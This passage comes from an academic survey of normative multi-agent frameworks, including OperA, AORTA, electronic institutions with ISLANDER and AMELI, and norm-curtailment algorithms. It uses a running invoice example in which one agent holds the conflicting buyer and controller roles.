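| Norms for separate roles | The hospital must ensure the organ's quality. CARREL must get the quality information from the hospital before assigning the organ. |
| Rule | Assigning an organ without this information is violation V1. |

The rule uses dynamic logic, a logic for describing what is true after an action:

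¬done(get_quality(organ, hospital)) → [assign(organ, recipient)] V1

If CARREL assigns an organ without first obtaining the quality information, V1 holds. The resulting procedure therefore requires the agent that allocates organs to query the hospital before making an assignment, and a police agent monitors for violations.

The logic makes each step explicit, but a person still has to decide what "appropriate" means. Here that decision is based on a royal decree that requires quality and safety. The steps can also lose part of the original requirement. The final rule alone requires CARREL only to obtain the information, so an assignment would satisfy it even if the hospital had reported a damaged organ. The design covers this in a separate scene, where the agents confirm that the organ has the proper quality before the assignment becomes final.

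Agents can also follow the links upwards, from a protocol to the norms behind it. Suppose a protocol puts step A before step B, and A is badly delayed. A simpler agent would wait, but an agent that can reason about norms could check whether they allow either order. If they do, it could do B first, which would break the protocol without violating any norm.

### What OperettA checks

Okouya and Dignum (2008) present *OperettA*, a prototype tool for drawing an OperA organization and checking it for mistakes. While the designer works, the tool rejects errors of form, such as two roles with the same name or two scenes with no transition between them. A reasoning program then compares the design with OperA's definitions. For instance, it advises the designer to add a dependency if two roles cooperate in a scene without one, and it can detect a dependency that needs a scene missing from the design.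 These checks find gaps in the design but do not detect conflicts between norms.

A separate analysis examines the norms. In Okouya and Dignum's only example, a role has the objective "buy food" and a norm that forbids spending money, and the tool reports a possible inconsistency. This resembles an indirect conflict because it depends on the fact that buying costs money. Okouya and Dignum do not explain how the tool gets this fact, but the ontology would be a natural place for it. A firm's ontology could record that settling an account implies paying.

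But OperettA would probably miss the clash between buyer and controller. The 2008 version analyses the organizational model, but the contracts that give both roles to one agent belong to the social model. Okouya and Dignum also say that the tool does not yet check different interpretations of norms or the effects of violations.

The designer can bar agents from playing two roles at the same time by declaring the roles in conflict, which Dignum and colleagues write as r ⊗ r′. Their example is banker and seller. MOISE has the opposite default, where two roles are incompatible until the designer declares otherwise. An agent in OperA may hold several social contracts at once, so if the designer forgets to declare a conflict, the same agent can play both roles.

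### Two contracts and one invoice

Suppose the firm has declared no conflict, and one agent signs a contract as buyer and another as controller, both without extra clauses. Translated into rules in the style of OMNI, the two norms are:

approved(Inv) ∧ ¬done(pay(Inv)) → [pass(day 5)] V_late

total(Inv) > 1000 → [pay(Inv)] V_limit

Here total(Inv) is the sum the agent will have paid on the invoice after the payment, including any instalments. With the €1,400 invoice, the agent triggers V_limit if it pays in full and V_late if it doesn't.

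The organization would struggle to notice this because Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues treat each enactment of a role as a different individual, even when the same agent enacts several. The firm would therefore see a buyer who paid late or a controller who overspent, but not that the agent behind the role had no way to comply. The agent decides for itself how to rank the objectives of its roles.

Before any invoice arrives, the agent could remove the clash by negotiating a clause in its contract as buyer under which it pays invoices up to €1,000 and passes larger ones to another buyer within a day. This would limit its duty to pay, and there are precedents for such changes. Besides Bob's shorter reading list, Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe a hospital's agent whose contract gives it three days instead of one to report the result of a transplant.

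Such a clause would be neater for the firm than splitting the buyer role in two, as a designer might in MOISE. Other buyers would keep the standard terms, and if the controller's limit fell to €800, the firm would only have to amend this agent's contract. But somebody has to see the need for the clause when the agent takes its second role. Each contract covers one role, so the firm's negotiator would have to look up the agent's other contracts and compare their norms, which the definition of a social contract does not require.

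Some terms also cannot be negotiated. Agents in institutional roles normally accept the role as written, and Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues apply this even to an outside agent that takes such a role. A budget controller would surely count as institutional, since its job is to protect the firm's interests. Only the buyer's duty is then negotiable. If the firm runs all its own agents and treats buyers as institutional too, neither contract can change, and the designer has to rewrite a role instead.

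Even a successful negotiation leaves the supplier unpaid if the firm has no second buyer to take over the invoice.

An interaction contract for the payment scene leaves the agents less room to negotiate. They might agree with the supplier on a later date if the buyer's norm allows it, but they could not agree to ignore the limit, because an interaction contract has to stay within the organizational and social models. If the scene required a controller to approve the buyer's payment, an agent holding both roles might make this agreement with itself, since the model counts its two enactments as separate individuals. A firm that wanted a different agent to check each payment would have to declare the two roles in conflict.

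The parties to a contract also can't foresee everything. In an example from Dignum and colleagues, a seller has two days to hand over a bicycle, after which the buyer has a day to pay €500. The sale is cancelled if the seller is late, and the price rises to €510 if the buyer is late. The contract has no clause for a buyer who doesn't pay the €510. Dignum and colleagues expect such gaps to be common and leave them to the organization's general norms, under which the organization might expel the buyer.

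The firm could also use a general norm as a backup for the invoice. OMNI defines a violation by its conditions, its sanction, the actions that repair the damage, and the roles responsible for detecting it. For example, when a reviewer misses a deadline, the conference removes the reviewer from the committee and assigns the paper to somebody else. For V_late, the firm could exempt controllers from the sanction, as it could in MOISE, and have a manager arrange the payment, but this repair would start only after the deadline.

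### Agents that reason about their organization

An agent that has to set its own priorities needs a way to understand what the organization expects. *A Framework for Organization-Aware Agents* (Jensen, Dignum and Villadsen, 2017) presents a component for this called AORTA (Adding Organizational Reasoning to Agents). AORTA attaches to agents that have explicit beliefs and goals, and leaves their ordinary reasoning unchanged.

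AORTA uses a simpler vocabulary than OperA, with roles, objectives, dependencies and obligations but no scenes. Jensen and colleagues show how to translate much of an OperA model into it. The central element is a conditional obligation with a deadline:

O_r(p < δ | c)

Once condition c holds, whoever has role r must ensure that p becomes true before δ. Landmarks turn into obligations of this form. In the laptop example, the line manager's obligation would be O_manager(L2 < L4 | L1). Once the request is on file (L1), the manager must confirm the need (L2) before the employee receives a decision (L4).

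The component works in a repeating cycle:

1. It checks which obligations have become active, which the agent has fulfilled and which it has violated.
2. It lists the agent's options, such as taking or leaving a role, pursuing an objective, delegating it or informing another agent.
3. It acts on at most one option, using rules that the agent's programmer has written.

Jensen and colleagues work through a case in which Dave wants a bridge built, Eve evaluates the bids, and Alice, Bob and Charlie compete. The bidders must bid by time 5. Bob bids 10 and Charlie bids 12, both on time, but Alice bids 6 after the deadline. All the agents can infer that Alice has violated her obligation. One of Eve's rules tells her to process only bids from agents without such a violation, so she ignores Alice's bid, even though it is the lowest, and chooses Bob's.

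No central program detected the violation. Each agent keeps its own beliefs about the organization, including who holds which role and who has broken a norm. These beliefs may be wrong or differ between agents. Any sanction depends on another agent deciding to respond.

AORTA offers little help when duties conflict. If buyers must pay the €1,400 invoice and controllers must return it unpaid, an agent with both roles would have both objectives among its options, because the component does not compare them. If its programmer had written a rule to pursue every obligatory objective, the agent could adopt one goal in the first cycle and the opposing goal in the next. It would then have to resolve the conflict through its ordinary reasoning.

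Other designs build priorities into the agent. Jensen and colleagues describe BOID, an architecture by Broersen and co-authors that ranks beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. An agent that puts obligations before desires is called "social". Such a ranking resolves conflicts between obligations and desires, but not between two obligations.

The original clash is harder still to represent, because AORTA can't express the controller's limit as an obligation. Its obligations require an agent to achieve a state, not to maintain one. On the day the invoice arrives, the agent has not overpaid, so an obligation not to overpay would count as fulfilled at once and disappear. The programmer could put the limit into the agent's action rules instead. In simplified notation, two invented rules might be:

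```
obj(paid(Inv)) : amount(Inv) <= 1000 -> commit(paid(Inv))
obj(paid(Inv)) : amount(Inv) > 1000  -> send(manager, decide(Inv))
```

The agent now pays small invoices and refers large ones to a manager. If the manager finds another buyer who pays within five days, the agent has fulfilled its obligation, because obligations in AORTA concern states, not actions. This is probably the best possible outcome for the firm. But the limit is now back in the agent's own program, which organization specifications were meant to avoid.

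The same restriction affects conflicts between roles, because a ban on holding two roles would also count as fulfilled at once. Jensen and colleagues therefore oblige an agent that already holds both roles to give one up. In the tender, an evaluator who belongs to a bidding consortium must stop being a bidder before that bid is evaluated. Their general formula for roles that should never go together has no deadline, and AORTA registers a violation only when a deadline passes. An agent could therefore remain both buyer and controller indefinitely without violating the obligation. The designer would have to add a deadline, such as the approval of the next invoice.

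### Evidence of use

The published evidence consists mostly of worked examples and prototypes. When Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues described OMNI in 2005, they had only begun work on software for it. Jensen and colleagues call their tender example an initial evaluation. They had an earlier version of AORTA running with the agent language Jason, but had not yet implemented the version in the paper or proved that its step-by-step rules agree with their logical definition of an obligation. None of these studies shows that an organization worked better because its agents had contracts.

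*OperA+* (Jiang, 2013), the version of OperA closest to practice, extends the model to groups of independent organizations that work together under several sets of regulations. Each context, such as a location or activity, gets its own norms and interaction structure, and Jiang proposes methods for checking whether agents comply and whether the regulations are consistent with each other. The framework is useful for a firm whose purchasing and finance departments write their own rules. Jiang applied it to international trade and the Dutch railways, evaluated the norms using European trade legislation, and ran simulations based on the models. These cases show that the approach can represent real regulations. Jiang leaves open whether it improves cooperation between organizations and how to measure any improvement.

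## Electronic institutions: rules enforced through controlled conversation

An electronic institution is a software environment in which agents can act only by sending messages. The software checks each message before delivering it and discards any that break the rules. This prevents most breaches, whereas an agent in OperA can break its contract and face the consequences. Researchers at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona developed the approach from the late 1990s, using the fish auction in the Catalan port of Blanes as their model.

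Noriega's *Regulating Virtual Interactions* describes how a fish auction house sells the catch. For each box of fish, the auctioneer starts at a high price and lowers it until a buyer says "mine". That word commits the buyer to buy the box, and the house can rely on the commitment because it checks buyers' credit before they bid. Noriega and his colleagues turned this procedure into a program called Fishmarket. They had to add a tie-breaking rule because two software agents with similar strategies could keep bidding at the same moment and block the auction. A later production system, MASFIT, lets remote buyers send software agents to bid in real auctions in several ports at once.

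### Acting by speaking

The messages are called illocutions, a term from the philosophy of language for utterances that do something, such as promising or requesting. Noriega writes them in this form:

λ(speaker, hearer; φ; t)

Here λ is the kind of act, φ is the content and t is the time. The hearer can be one agent or a group.

Physical actions need a message to represent them. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, compares this to correspondence chess, where a player moves a piece by sending a letter. In the fish auction, the auctioneer's announcement that a box is sold triggers the transfer of money from the buyer's account.

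Someone has to set up the arrangements that connect the messages to the world. Noriega calls these grounding conventions, and his examples include the labels on the boxes, the buyers' credit lines and the delivery of the fish. Anything the agents do outside the institution does not count within it.

### The four elements

In *An Integrated Development Environment for Electronic Institutions*, Arcos, Esteva and colleagues build institutions from four elements, which they illustrate with a double auction, a market where both buyers and sellers make offers.

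The dialogical framework defines the vocabulary, the kinds of message and the roles. The double auction has an internal role, trade manager, and three external roles: trader, buyer and seller. Only the institution's own staff agents may hold internal roles, whereas OperA lets an outside agent take an institutional role. The designer can declare two roles incompatible throughout the institution, such as trade manager and trader. One role can also include others. For example, a trader may act as a buyer or a seller.

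A scene is a bounded interaction between roles, and its protocol is a graph whose nodes are states of the conversation. Each arc leads to another state and is labelled with either a message pattern or a timeout. The pattern specifies which role may send what to which role, and the designer can add constraints, for example that each bid must exceed the last one. The designer also sets how many agents each role needs and at which states they may enter or leave. Any message without a matching arc from the current state is forbidden, so the designer doesn't have to write down most prohibitions.

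The performative structure connects scenes through transitions, which route agents according to their roles. A transition may let an agent choose its next scene, make several agents wait for each other, or send one agent into several scenes at once. In the double auction, the trade manager matches traders in a single meeting room, and they then move to a trade room as buyers and sellers. The software opens as many trade rooms as the traders need.

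Normative rules create duties that can carry over from one scene to another. In simplified form:

uttered(s, m) ∧ conditions → uttered(s′, m′) ∧ conditions′

If an agent sends message m in scene s and the conditions hold, somebody must send m′ in scene s′. For instance, a buyer who accepts a price in the auction must later send a payment. Like other obligations, these rules are hard to regiment, so agents can still break them.

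### ISLANDER specifies, AMELI runs

The designer draws the institution in ISLANDER, a graphical editor that checks the specification and exports it as an XML file. AMELI, a separate platform, can run any institution specified in such a file, so changing the rules means loading a new file instead of reprogramming the platform. Both tools belong to the Electronic Institutions Integrated Development Environment (EIDE), which also includes a simulator, a monitoring tool and a program that generates skeleton code for agents. Outside developers can write their agents in any programming language.

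According to Arcos and colleagues, ISLANDER checks four things:

- Every element that the specification refers to exists.
- Agents cannot get stuck between scenes, each role can reach its scenes, and agents can always reach the exit.
- Within each scene, every state is reachable from the start and can lead to an end.
- Agents can reach the scenes where the normative rules require them to send a message.

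The last check is fairly weak, because an agent may reach the right scene but be forbidden to send the required message there. Arcos and colleagues recommend simulating the institution with different populations of agents before opening it, to find problems that only show up in operation.

### One buyer, from admission to exit

Suppose an agent buys fish for a restaurant in an electronic version of the Blanes auction. AMELI's institution manager admits the agent and connects it to a governor, a program that passes messages between the agent and the institution. The agent can communicate only with its governor. In the buyer admission scene, the auction house checks the agent's identity and credit. The agent then asks to move to the auction room, and the program that manages the room lets it in when the auctioneer is ready and there is fish to sell.

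The auctioneer opens at €60 for a box of hake and has come down to €42 when the agent decides to buy. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, in *AMELI*, describe what happens to such a message:

1. The agent asks its governor to say "mine" in this scene. The governor accepts the request for processing, refuses it as incorrect, or replies that it doesn't understand.
2. The governor forwards an accepted request to the scene manager.
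3. The scene manager looks for an arc from the current state that matches the message, and checks any constraints on that arc.
4. If the message is valid, the scene manager moves the conversation to the next state, records the details and delivers the message through the recipients' governors.
5. If the message is invalid, the governor tells the agent why it failed, and the conversation stays where it was.

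In a demonstration by Esteva and colleagues, a buyer called BIGWire bids €18 for zero units. The scene manager rejects the bid because it violates a constraint in the specification.

The restaurant's agent now owes €42. Its governor has a rule that anyone who accepts a price must pay it, so when the agent says "mine", the governor records a pending obligation:

⟨agent, pay €42 for the box, settlement scene⟩

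The governor also creates a temporary rule that detects this payment. When the agent sends the payment message in the settlement scene, the governor deletes the obligation and the rule. Until then, the agent can ask its governor what it still owes.

The list of obligations does not by itself stop the agent from leaving the institution, because AMELI's exit operation, as Esteva and colleagues define it, requires only that the agent has left every scene and transition. To stop a buyer from leaving with unpaid debts, the designer has to use the graphs. Noriega specifies the states at which each role may leave a scene, so that buyers can leave only once they have paid. The designer must cover every route. In the Blanes specification, buyers can also go straight from the auction room to the exit, which is convenient for an agent that bought nothing, but a winner must not be able to use that route.

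Even a winning buyer who cannot leave the settlement scene may never pay. The auction house reduces its risk by checking credit in advance and keeping the fish until the buyer has paid.

### Testing whether anyone can comply

Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *Verifying Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*, proposed a test in 2004 for whether an institution's norms prevent every compliant run. The test covers obligations of the kind above and integrity norms, which define combinations of messages that must not occur:

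uttered(s₁, m₁) ∧ … ∧ uttered(sₙ, mₙ) ∧ conditions → ⊥

The symbol ⊥ stands for a violation. An institution is norm consistent if at least one complete run contains no violation and leaves no obligation pending.

To find such a run, the program takes one path through the scenes at a time, fills in the variables, such as the agents, prices and times, and evaluates the norms. If all the norms hold, it has found an example of how to comply. The designer has to give each variable a finite list of possible values, since otherwise the search might never finish. Even then, the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

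For the invoice example, suppose the firm has an admission scene where agents register their roles, an approval scene and a payment scene. In simplified notation, the two norms are:

approved(Inv, V, A, t) → paid(A, Inv, V, t′) ∧ t′ ≤ t + 5 days

registered(A, controller) ∧ paid(A, Inv, V, t′) ∧ Total > 1000 → ⊥

A is the agent responsible for the payment, V is the amount of the invoice, and Total is the sum A has paid on it, including instalments. The second norm can connect two roles held by one agent because each message in this formalism carries the sender's identity and role, whereas OperA treats the two roles as separate individuals.

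Suppose the list of amounts contains €600 and €1,400. The program tries a run in which an agent registers for both roles, receives an approved invoice for €600 and pays it the next day. The run has no violation and no pending obligation, so the institution passes. This agent can't lawfully handle a €1,400 invoice, but the test doesn't report that because one compliant run is enough to pass.

The institution fails the test only if every possible run leads to a breach or an unfulfilled duty. It could therefore pass even if every invoice were for €1,400. If the manager can reject an invoice in the approval scene, a run where that happens is compliant, because nobody has to pay the invoice.

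A designer who already suspects the clash can get a better answer by restricting the search to runs in which an agent with both roles receives an approved invoice for €1,400. The program would then find no compliant run. Detecting and diagnosing runs that fail partway through would help designers who don't know where to look, but Esteva and colleagues leave this to future work.

Amounts that the firm learns only at run time are another difficulty. Even the restricted search would miss the clash if it included no amount above €1,000. Including every whole-euro amount up to €10,000 would be safer, but three invoices would then have a trillion possible combinations. One amount on each side of the limit would be enough in this example, but with many interacting limits it would be harder to choose a small set that covers every case.

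The test also assumes that the norms stay the same throughout a run. Say a manager approves an invoice for €900 on Monday, and on Wednesday the firm lowers the controller's limit to €800. The agent could have paid under the old rules, and under the new ones it might never have received the invoice. Now it has a duty to pay an invoice that exceeds the limit. Noriega says the rules cannot change without a new specification, so the firm could repeat the test whenever it writes one. The test would have to include all invoices still unpaid.

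### The invoice at run time

In the version of AMELI that Esteva and colleagues describe, the governors manage obligations but have no integrity norms, so the designer has to express the controller's limit as a constraint on the payment message. Such constraints depend on what agents have said in the same scene, and the scene manager may have no record that a buyer is also a controller elsewhere. A staff agent could solve this by announcing each payer's limit when the scene opens.

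When the agent tries to pay the €1,400, the scene manager rejects the message and the governor reports the reason. But the governor still lists the payment as a pending obligation, and AMELI, like MOISE, doesn't connect the rejection with the obligation. AMELI also doesn't record a breach after five days, because its obligations have no deadlines and stay on the list until the agent fulfils them.

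The firm could avoid the clash by declaring the buyer and controller roles incompatible. This restriction would cover the whole institution, whereas the 2013 MOISE specification compared roles only within a group. Without the restriction, an agent can be active in several scenes at once, and a conflict can spread from one scene to another. Researchers later designed algorithms for this problem.

### The dispute over blocking

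Noriega calls this kind of institution strict and rigid. He defends it for electronic commerce, where participants need stable rules and want to know in advance who bears which risk. He is less sure about hospitals, because doctors face atypical cases that no protocol covers. Public procurement also involves discretion. If some improper behaviour is unavoidable there, he asks, should the software just record it, impose penalties or call in human authorities?

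A firm's accounts department faces similar cases. If the €1,400 invoice comes from an electricity company that is about to cut off the supply, a manager may well prefer breaching the limit to losing power. The designer could add an arc that allows the payment with a manager's approval, but can do this only for exceptions that somebody has foreseen.

*Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) treats conflicts between norms as a key reason for letting agents break them. The right choice may depend on the situation, and a designer may be unable to specify it for every case. Its example is a British driver who finds the left side of the road blocked by a landslip. The sensible thing is to drive carefully around it on the right, although the rule forbids this.

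The argument applies especially to the invoice, where strict regimentation always favours the prohibition because it is easier to implement, even though nobody at the firm has decided that the limit matters more than paying suppliers on time.

Vázquez-Salceda, Aldewereld and Dignum (2004), in *Norms in Multiagent Systems*, object that ISLANDER cannot specify explicit prohibitions, permissions or sanctions, and has no operators for time. *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions* (Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues, 2007), a later joint paper by researchers from Utrecht and Barcelona, repeats the complaint that existing implementations severely limit agents' autonomy.

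Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues also object that ISLANDER covers only messages. d'Inverno and colleagues would represent other actions by messages, which works well if the message causes the action, as when the auctioneer's announcement triggers a transfer. It doesn't work if an agent can act without sending a message. A purchasing agent with its own company card could pay the €1,400 without involving its governor. MOISE has the same gap. *Implementing Norms that Govern Non-Dialogical Actions* illustrates the problem with a simplified soccer game in which players may not leave the field during play. A player who walks off sends no message for the software to reject, so the software would need another way to detect the violation.

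### Detecting breaches and repairing the damage

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues propose that the platform help enforcement agents watch for breaches. They would put actions on a watch list, and the platform would raise an alarm when an agent starts or completes one. A shared clock would signal when a deadline passes, so enforcement agents don't have to check every second.

How closely the platform can monitor a norm depends on what the norm governs. It can check access rights whenever it needs to. It might run more demanding checks at night, or at random like security checks on airline passengers. Some checks require outside knowledge, for example whether the information in a police register is wrong, so the platform has to delegate them to somebody who has that knowledge. It can only infer an agent's private reasoning from something observable.

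As in OMNI, each norm would come with a sanction and a repair. In their example, an agent that allocates organs for transplant may not assign an organ before checking that it is compatible with the patient. If it starts an assignment without this check, an alarm goes off. The system reports the violation to the board as a sanction, stops the assignment and logs the incident. The assignment resumes once the agent checks compatibility. Governance graphs, which researchers have since tested on language-model agents, also combine sanctions with repairs.

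Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues advise designers to resolve conflicts between norms before the system runs, because they know of no efficient way to reason about exceptions at run time. Their example is two articles from Dutch rules on criminal registers. One requires the system to record certain automated retrievals of data, and the other exempts retrievals that result from a reported link between registers. A designer could merge both articles into one rule, but would then struggle to update it when the law changed. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues prefer to keep the articles separate, mark the second as an exception to the first, and let a program produce the merged rule. They were still developing this program in 2004.

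The firm could similarly exempt controllers from the buyer's duty for invoices above €1,000. This is curtailment, which narrows one norm until the two no longer overlap. As in the other frameworks, the firm would still need another way to get the supplier paid.

### Rules that can block or punish

The Barcelona researchers accepted much of this criticism. *Constraint rule-based programming of norms for electronic institutions* (García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2008) argues that a forbidden action can bring benefits that the designers did not foresee and that outweigh the penalty. The researchers propose a language in which a designer can state explicit obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and decide what happens when an agent breaks one.

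Their system keeps a set of facts called the state of affairs, which includes what each agent is obliged, permitted and forbidden to do. Agents add the actions they are attempting. The system then applies rules that add or delete facts to produce the next state. In the auction, for example, rules remove a bid that the buyer can't afford. If one valid bid remains, another rule determines the winner and adds an obligation to pay.

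The controller's limit could take either of two forms, written here as invented rules in simplified notation:

```
attempt(pay(A,Inv,V)) & controller(A) & V > 1000
   -> del(attempt(pay(A,Inv,V)))

attempt(pay(A,Inv,V)) & controller(A) & V > 1000
   -> add(fine(A,50))
```

The first rule regiments the limit by deleting the attempted payment. The second leaves the payment in place and fines the agent €50. Under the second rule, the agent could pay the electricity company and accept the fine, or the firm could add an exception for emergencies.

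Because the agents' obligations and prohibitions are in the same set of facts, another rule could look for clashes between them:

```
obliged(A,X) & forbidden(A,X) -> add(obliged(manager,decide(A,X)))
```

This rule refers the decision to a manager whenever an agent is both required and forbidden to do the same thing. X can stand for any action, so the designer doesn't have to foresee each clash, as with the detector for MOISE. But the rule finds only direct conflicts, so it would miss one between a duty to "settle the account" and a ban on paying unless another rule linked settling to paying.

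A designer can also make some prohibitions in an institution impossible to break and attach penalties to others, depending on the context. A firm might block all payments to unknown bank accounts but only fine a controller who exceeds the limit.

García-Camino and colleagues demonstrate the language by specifying a Dutch auction, the falling-price format used in Blanes. The example shows that the language can express a realistic set of rules, but it doesn't show whether agents behave better when they can break some of them. In an electronic institution, only messages and the passage of time can trigger rules written in the language, so the agent with the company card could still overspend without triggering either version of the limit.

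## Algorithms that find and resolve clashes between role norms

MOISE, OperA and electronic institutions resolve the clash over the €1,400 invoice only if a designer has foreseen it, and otherwise leave it to the agent. *Normative conflict resolution in multi-agent systems* (Vasconcelos, Kollingbaum and Norman, 2008) presents algorithms that find such clashes while the system runs and resolve them by rewriting one of the norms. The work grew out of research on virtual organizations, in which agents with different owners take on roles and cooperate through software. An agent there may be subject to norms from several roles, and no single designer sees them all in advance.

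Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, give the example of two norms about sharing information. The first forbids everyone to share any information with agent ag1. A later norm obliges everyone to share one item, info1, with all other agents. The norms clash only over sharing info1 with ag1, so the software can narrow the ban to "any information except info1", or narrow the duty to "all agents except ag1". Either change, called curtailment, ends the conflict and leaves the rest of both norms in force. The difficult parts are finding exactly where two norms overlap and deciding which one to narrow.

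### Writing the norms with variables

Suppose that agent a1 is both buyer and controller, and that on day 10 the firm approves the €600 invoice and the €1,400 invoice. In the notation of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a1's norms could be:

⟨O_{a1:buyer} pay(I, V) ∘ {V = amount(I)}, 10, 10, 15⟩

⟨F_{a1:R} pay(J, W) ∘ {W > 1000}, 1, 1, ∞⟩

O marks an obligation and F a prohibition. Words that start with a capital letter are variables, and the constraints in curly brackets limit their values. The action pay(I, V) is a payment that brings the total paid on invoice I to V euros, including any earlier instalments. The three numbers are the days on which the norm is introduced, becomes active and expires. The first norm obliges a1, as buyer, to pay each approved invoice in full between day 10 and day 15. The second prohibits a1, in any role, from bringing the total paid on any invoice above €1,000.

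The variable R in the second norm is needed to make the limit apply to a1 in every role, because this method ties each action to a role as well as to an agent. If the firm addressed the limit to a1 as controller, the software would compare "buyer" with "controller", find that they differ and report no conflict. The agent could then pay the €1,400 as buyer without breaking any norm. OperA has a similar problem because it treats an agent's two roles as separate individuals.

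Vasconcelos and colleagues use rules that add norms in response to actions, so the firm would not have to write this norm by hand for each agent. For example, when a commander asks an intelligence officer for information, a rule gives the officer a duty to supply it within five ticks of the clock. A similar rule could add the limit whenever an agent registers as controller, and another could add the duty to pay when an invoice is approved. The rules have to contain these conditions because the method does not cover conditional norms.

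### Finding the overlap

The software compares the norms by unification, a standard operation in automated theorem proving that looks for values of the variables that make two expressions identical. It can unify pay(I, V) with pay(J, W) by setting J to I and W to V, but it cannot unify either with refund(J, W). For the invoice, it runs three tests:

1. Do the agent, role and action unify? They do, if R is buyer, J is I and W is V.
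2. Can the constraints of both norms hold at once? V must equal the amount of the invoice and also exceed 1,000. The €1,400 invoice meets both constraints, but the €600 invoice does not.
3. Are both norms active at the same time? They are, from day 10 to day 15.

The norms pass all three tests, so they conflict, but only for invoices above €1,000. Unification alone would have reported a conflict over the €600 invoice too. The second test uses an off-the-shelf constraint solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a set of conditions.

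The software also reports an overlap between a permission and a prohibition, although an agent can obey both.

When an action has several numerical variables, the overlap is a region. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an obligation to place a sensor on a grid, with X between 10 and 50 and Y between 5 and 45. A prohibition on placing the same sensor covers X from 5 to 60 and Y from 15 to 40. They clash in the rectangle where X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 15 and 40. (The article prints the upper bound for X as 60, and Santos and colleagues repeat this in their survey, but the obligation stops at 50.)

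### Curtailing one norm, then the other

To curtail a norm, the software negates each constraint of the other norm. It makes a copy of the curtailed norm for each negated constraint and discards any copy that could never apply. For this step, it also treats fixed names, such as "buyer", as constraints.

If the firm curtails the duty, the limit's constraint W > 1000 becomes V ≤ 1000, and one copy survives:

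O_{a1:buyer} pay(I, V) ∘ {V = amount(I), V ≤ 1000}

The agent must pay the €600 invoice. It no longer has to pay the €1,400 invoice, which the limit still forbids it from paying.

If the firm curtails the limit instead, two copies survive:

F_{a1:R} pay(J, W) ∘ {W > 1000, R ≠ buyer}

F_{a1:R} pay(J, W) ∘ {W > 1000, W ≠ amount(J)}

Both copies of the prohibition apply. The first forbids large payments in any role except buyer, and the second forbids large payments that differ from the invoice amount. The agent must now pay the €1,400 as buyer, but it may not pay it as controller or pay €1,500 by mistake. One copy would be enough to end the conflict, but Vasconcelos and colleagues keep every usable copy to preserve as much of the original norm as possible.

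Both results are free of conflict, but they affect the firm very differently. The first leaves the supplier unpaid unless another buyer takes over. The second removes the limit for every correctly invoiced payment that a1 makes as buyer, and these are the payments the limit was mainly meant to restrict. There is also no breach to sanction or record, because the agent now complies with the rewritten norm.

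The second result also leaves the exception to the limit in place after the duty expires on day 15, because a curtailed norm keeps its original dates. On day 20, a1 could still pay a €5,000 invoice as buyer without breaking the limit. To prevent this, the firm's software would have to remove expired duties and undo the changes they caused.

### Which norm gives way

When two norms overlap, Vasconcelos and colleagues use policies written by the organization to determine which one to curtail. Each policy describes two norms and a condition, and the software curtails the first norm if the condition holds. Two of their policies come from legal practice.

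Under *lex posterior*, the more recent norm prevails. The firm introduced the limit on day 1 and the duty on day 10, so the software would curtail the limit. It would do the same after every later approval, because each creates a newer duty. Recency is a sensible guide when somebody changes their mind about a rule, but it works badly when a standing limit applies to a stream of routine orders. Santos and colleagues report that Şensoy and co-authors apply the principle only to norms from the same authority, since the order in which different authorities issue norms can mislead. So it would not apply here if the purchasing department issued the duty and the finance department issued the limit.

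Under *lex superior*, the norm with the higher-ranking authority prevails. Each norm names the agent and role to whom its addressee must answer, and the organization ranks the roles. If the addressee answers to the finance director for the limit and to a lower-ranking purchasing manager for the duty, the software curtails the duty. The policy doesn't resolve the clash if the ranking places neither role above the other, as when the heads of purchasing and finance have equal rank.

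When no policy requires the software to curtail an existing norm, it curtails the one it is adding. In the example, it would curtail the duty, whereas under recency it would curtail the existing norm. An earlier version of the method always curtailed prohibitions, to leave agents as many choices as possible. A firm would probably not want its spending limits curtailed this way.

A firm that combines a recency policy with an authority policy would have to restrict the recency policy to norms whose authorities have equal rank. When the software adds a norm, it first looks for a policy that would curtail the existing norm in the pair, and applies any it finds. Existing norms are normally older than the new one, so an unrestricted recency policy would curtail the finance director's limit despite the authority policy.

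### Keeping the set consistent

The software checks each new norm against all the existing ones, which keeps the whole set free of the conflicts it can detect. Removing a norm is harder, because the software may have curtailed other norms to fit it. Suppose the software has curtailed the duty to pay invoices so that it covers only those within a €1,000 limit, and on day 12 the firm abolishes the limit. If the software only deleted the limit, the duty would stay curtailed. The software therefore keeps a history of every norm it has added. To remove the limit, it returns to the state before the limit was added and adds the later norms again in order, which restores the agent's duty to pay the €1,400 invoice.

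Resolving conflicts by curtailing norms can be slow. If a new norm conflicts with *n* existing norms that each have *c* constraints, and the software curtails the new norm every time, it can produce *cⁿ* copies of that norm. With three constraints each and ten conflicts, that would be 59,049 copies. Vasconcelos and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, and suggest capping the number of copies or dividing the norms among separate activities.

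The method also needs a record of agents' actions to check whether they comply. In *Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments via Unification and Constraints*, Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that agents report their own actions, which works only if the agents are honest. For agents the organization can't trust, the paper proposes governors like those in AMELI.

### Clashes that arise through other actions or other agents

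Unification alone would miss the clash if buyers had to "settle the account" instead of paying. To find such indirect conflicts, Vasconcelos and colleagues add a list of facts called domain axioms, such as:

settle(I, V) → pay(I, V)

The software uses this fact to replace the duty to settle with a duty to pay, and then runs the usual tests. It can follow a chain of such facts, and one action may lead to several others. Someone still has to write the list, which the article acknowledges is not trivial.

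In its main example, the commander of team A must evacuate stranded aid workers, which implies gathering intelligence, flying a helicopter to the area and lifting the workers out. But helicopters are forbidden to fly in bad weather, and the weather has turned bad. The software finds the clash between the duty to evacuate and the ban on flying, and can resolve it by allowing a flight to the workers' location. It can also examine a plan in which team B flies its own helicopters. Team B needs information about the area that team A is forbidden to share, so this plan requires an exception to a different prohibition.

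The software shows people both options and lets them decide. This is sensible because the first exception permits the flight without making it safer. The same caution applies to a firm whose payment limit protects it from fraud.

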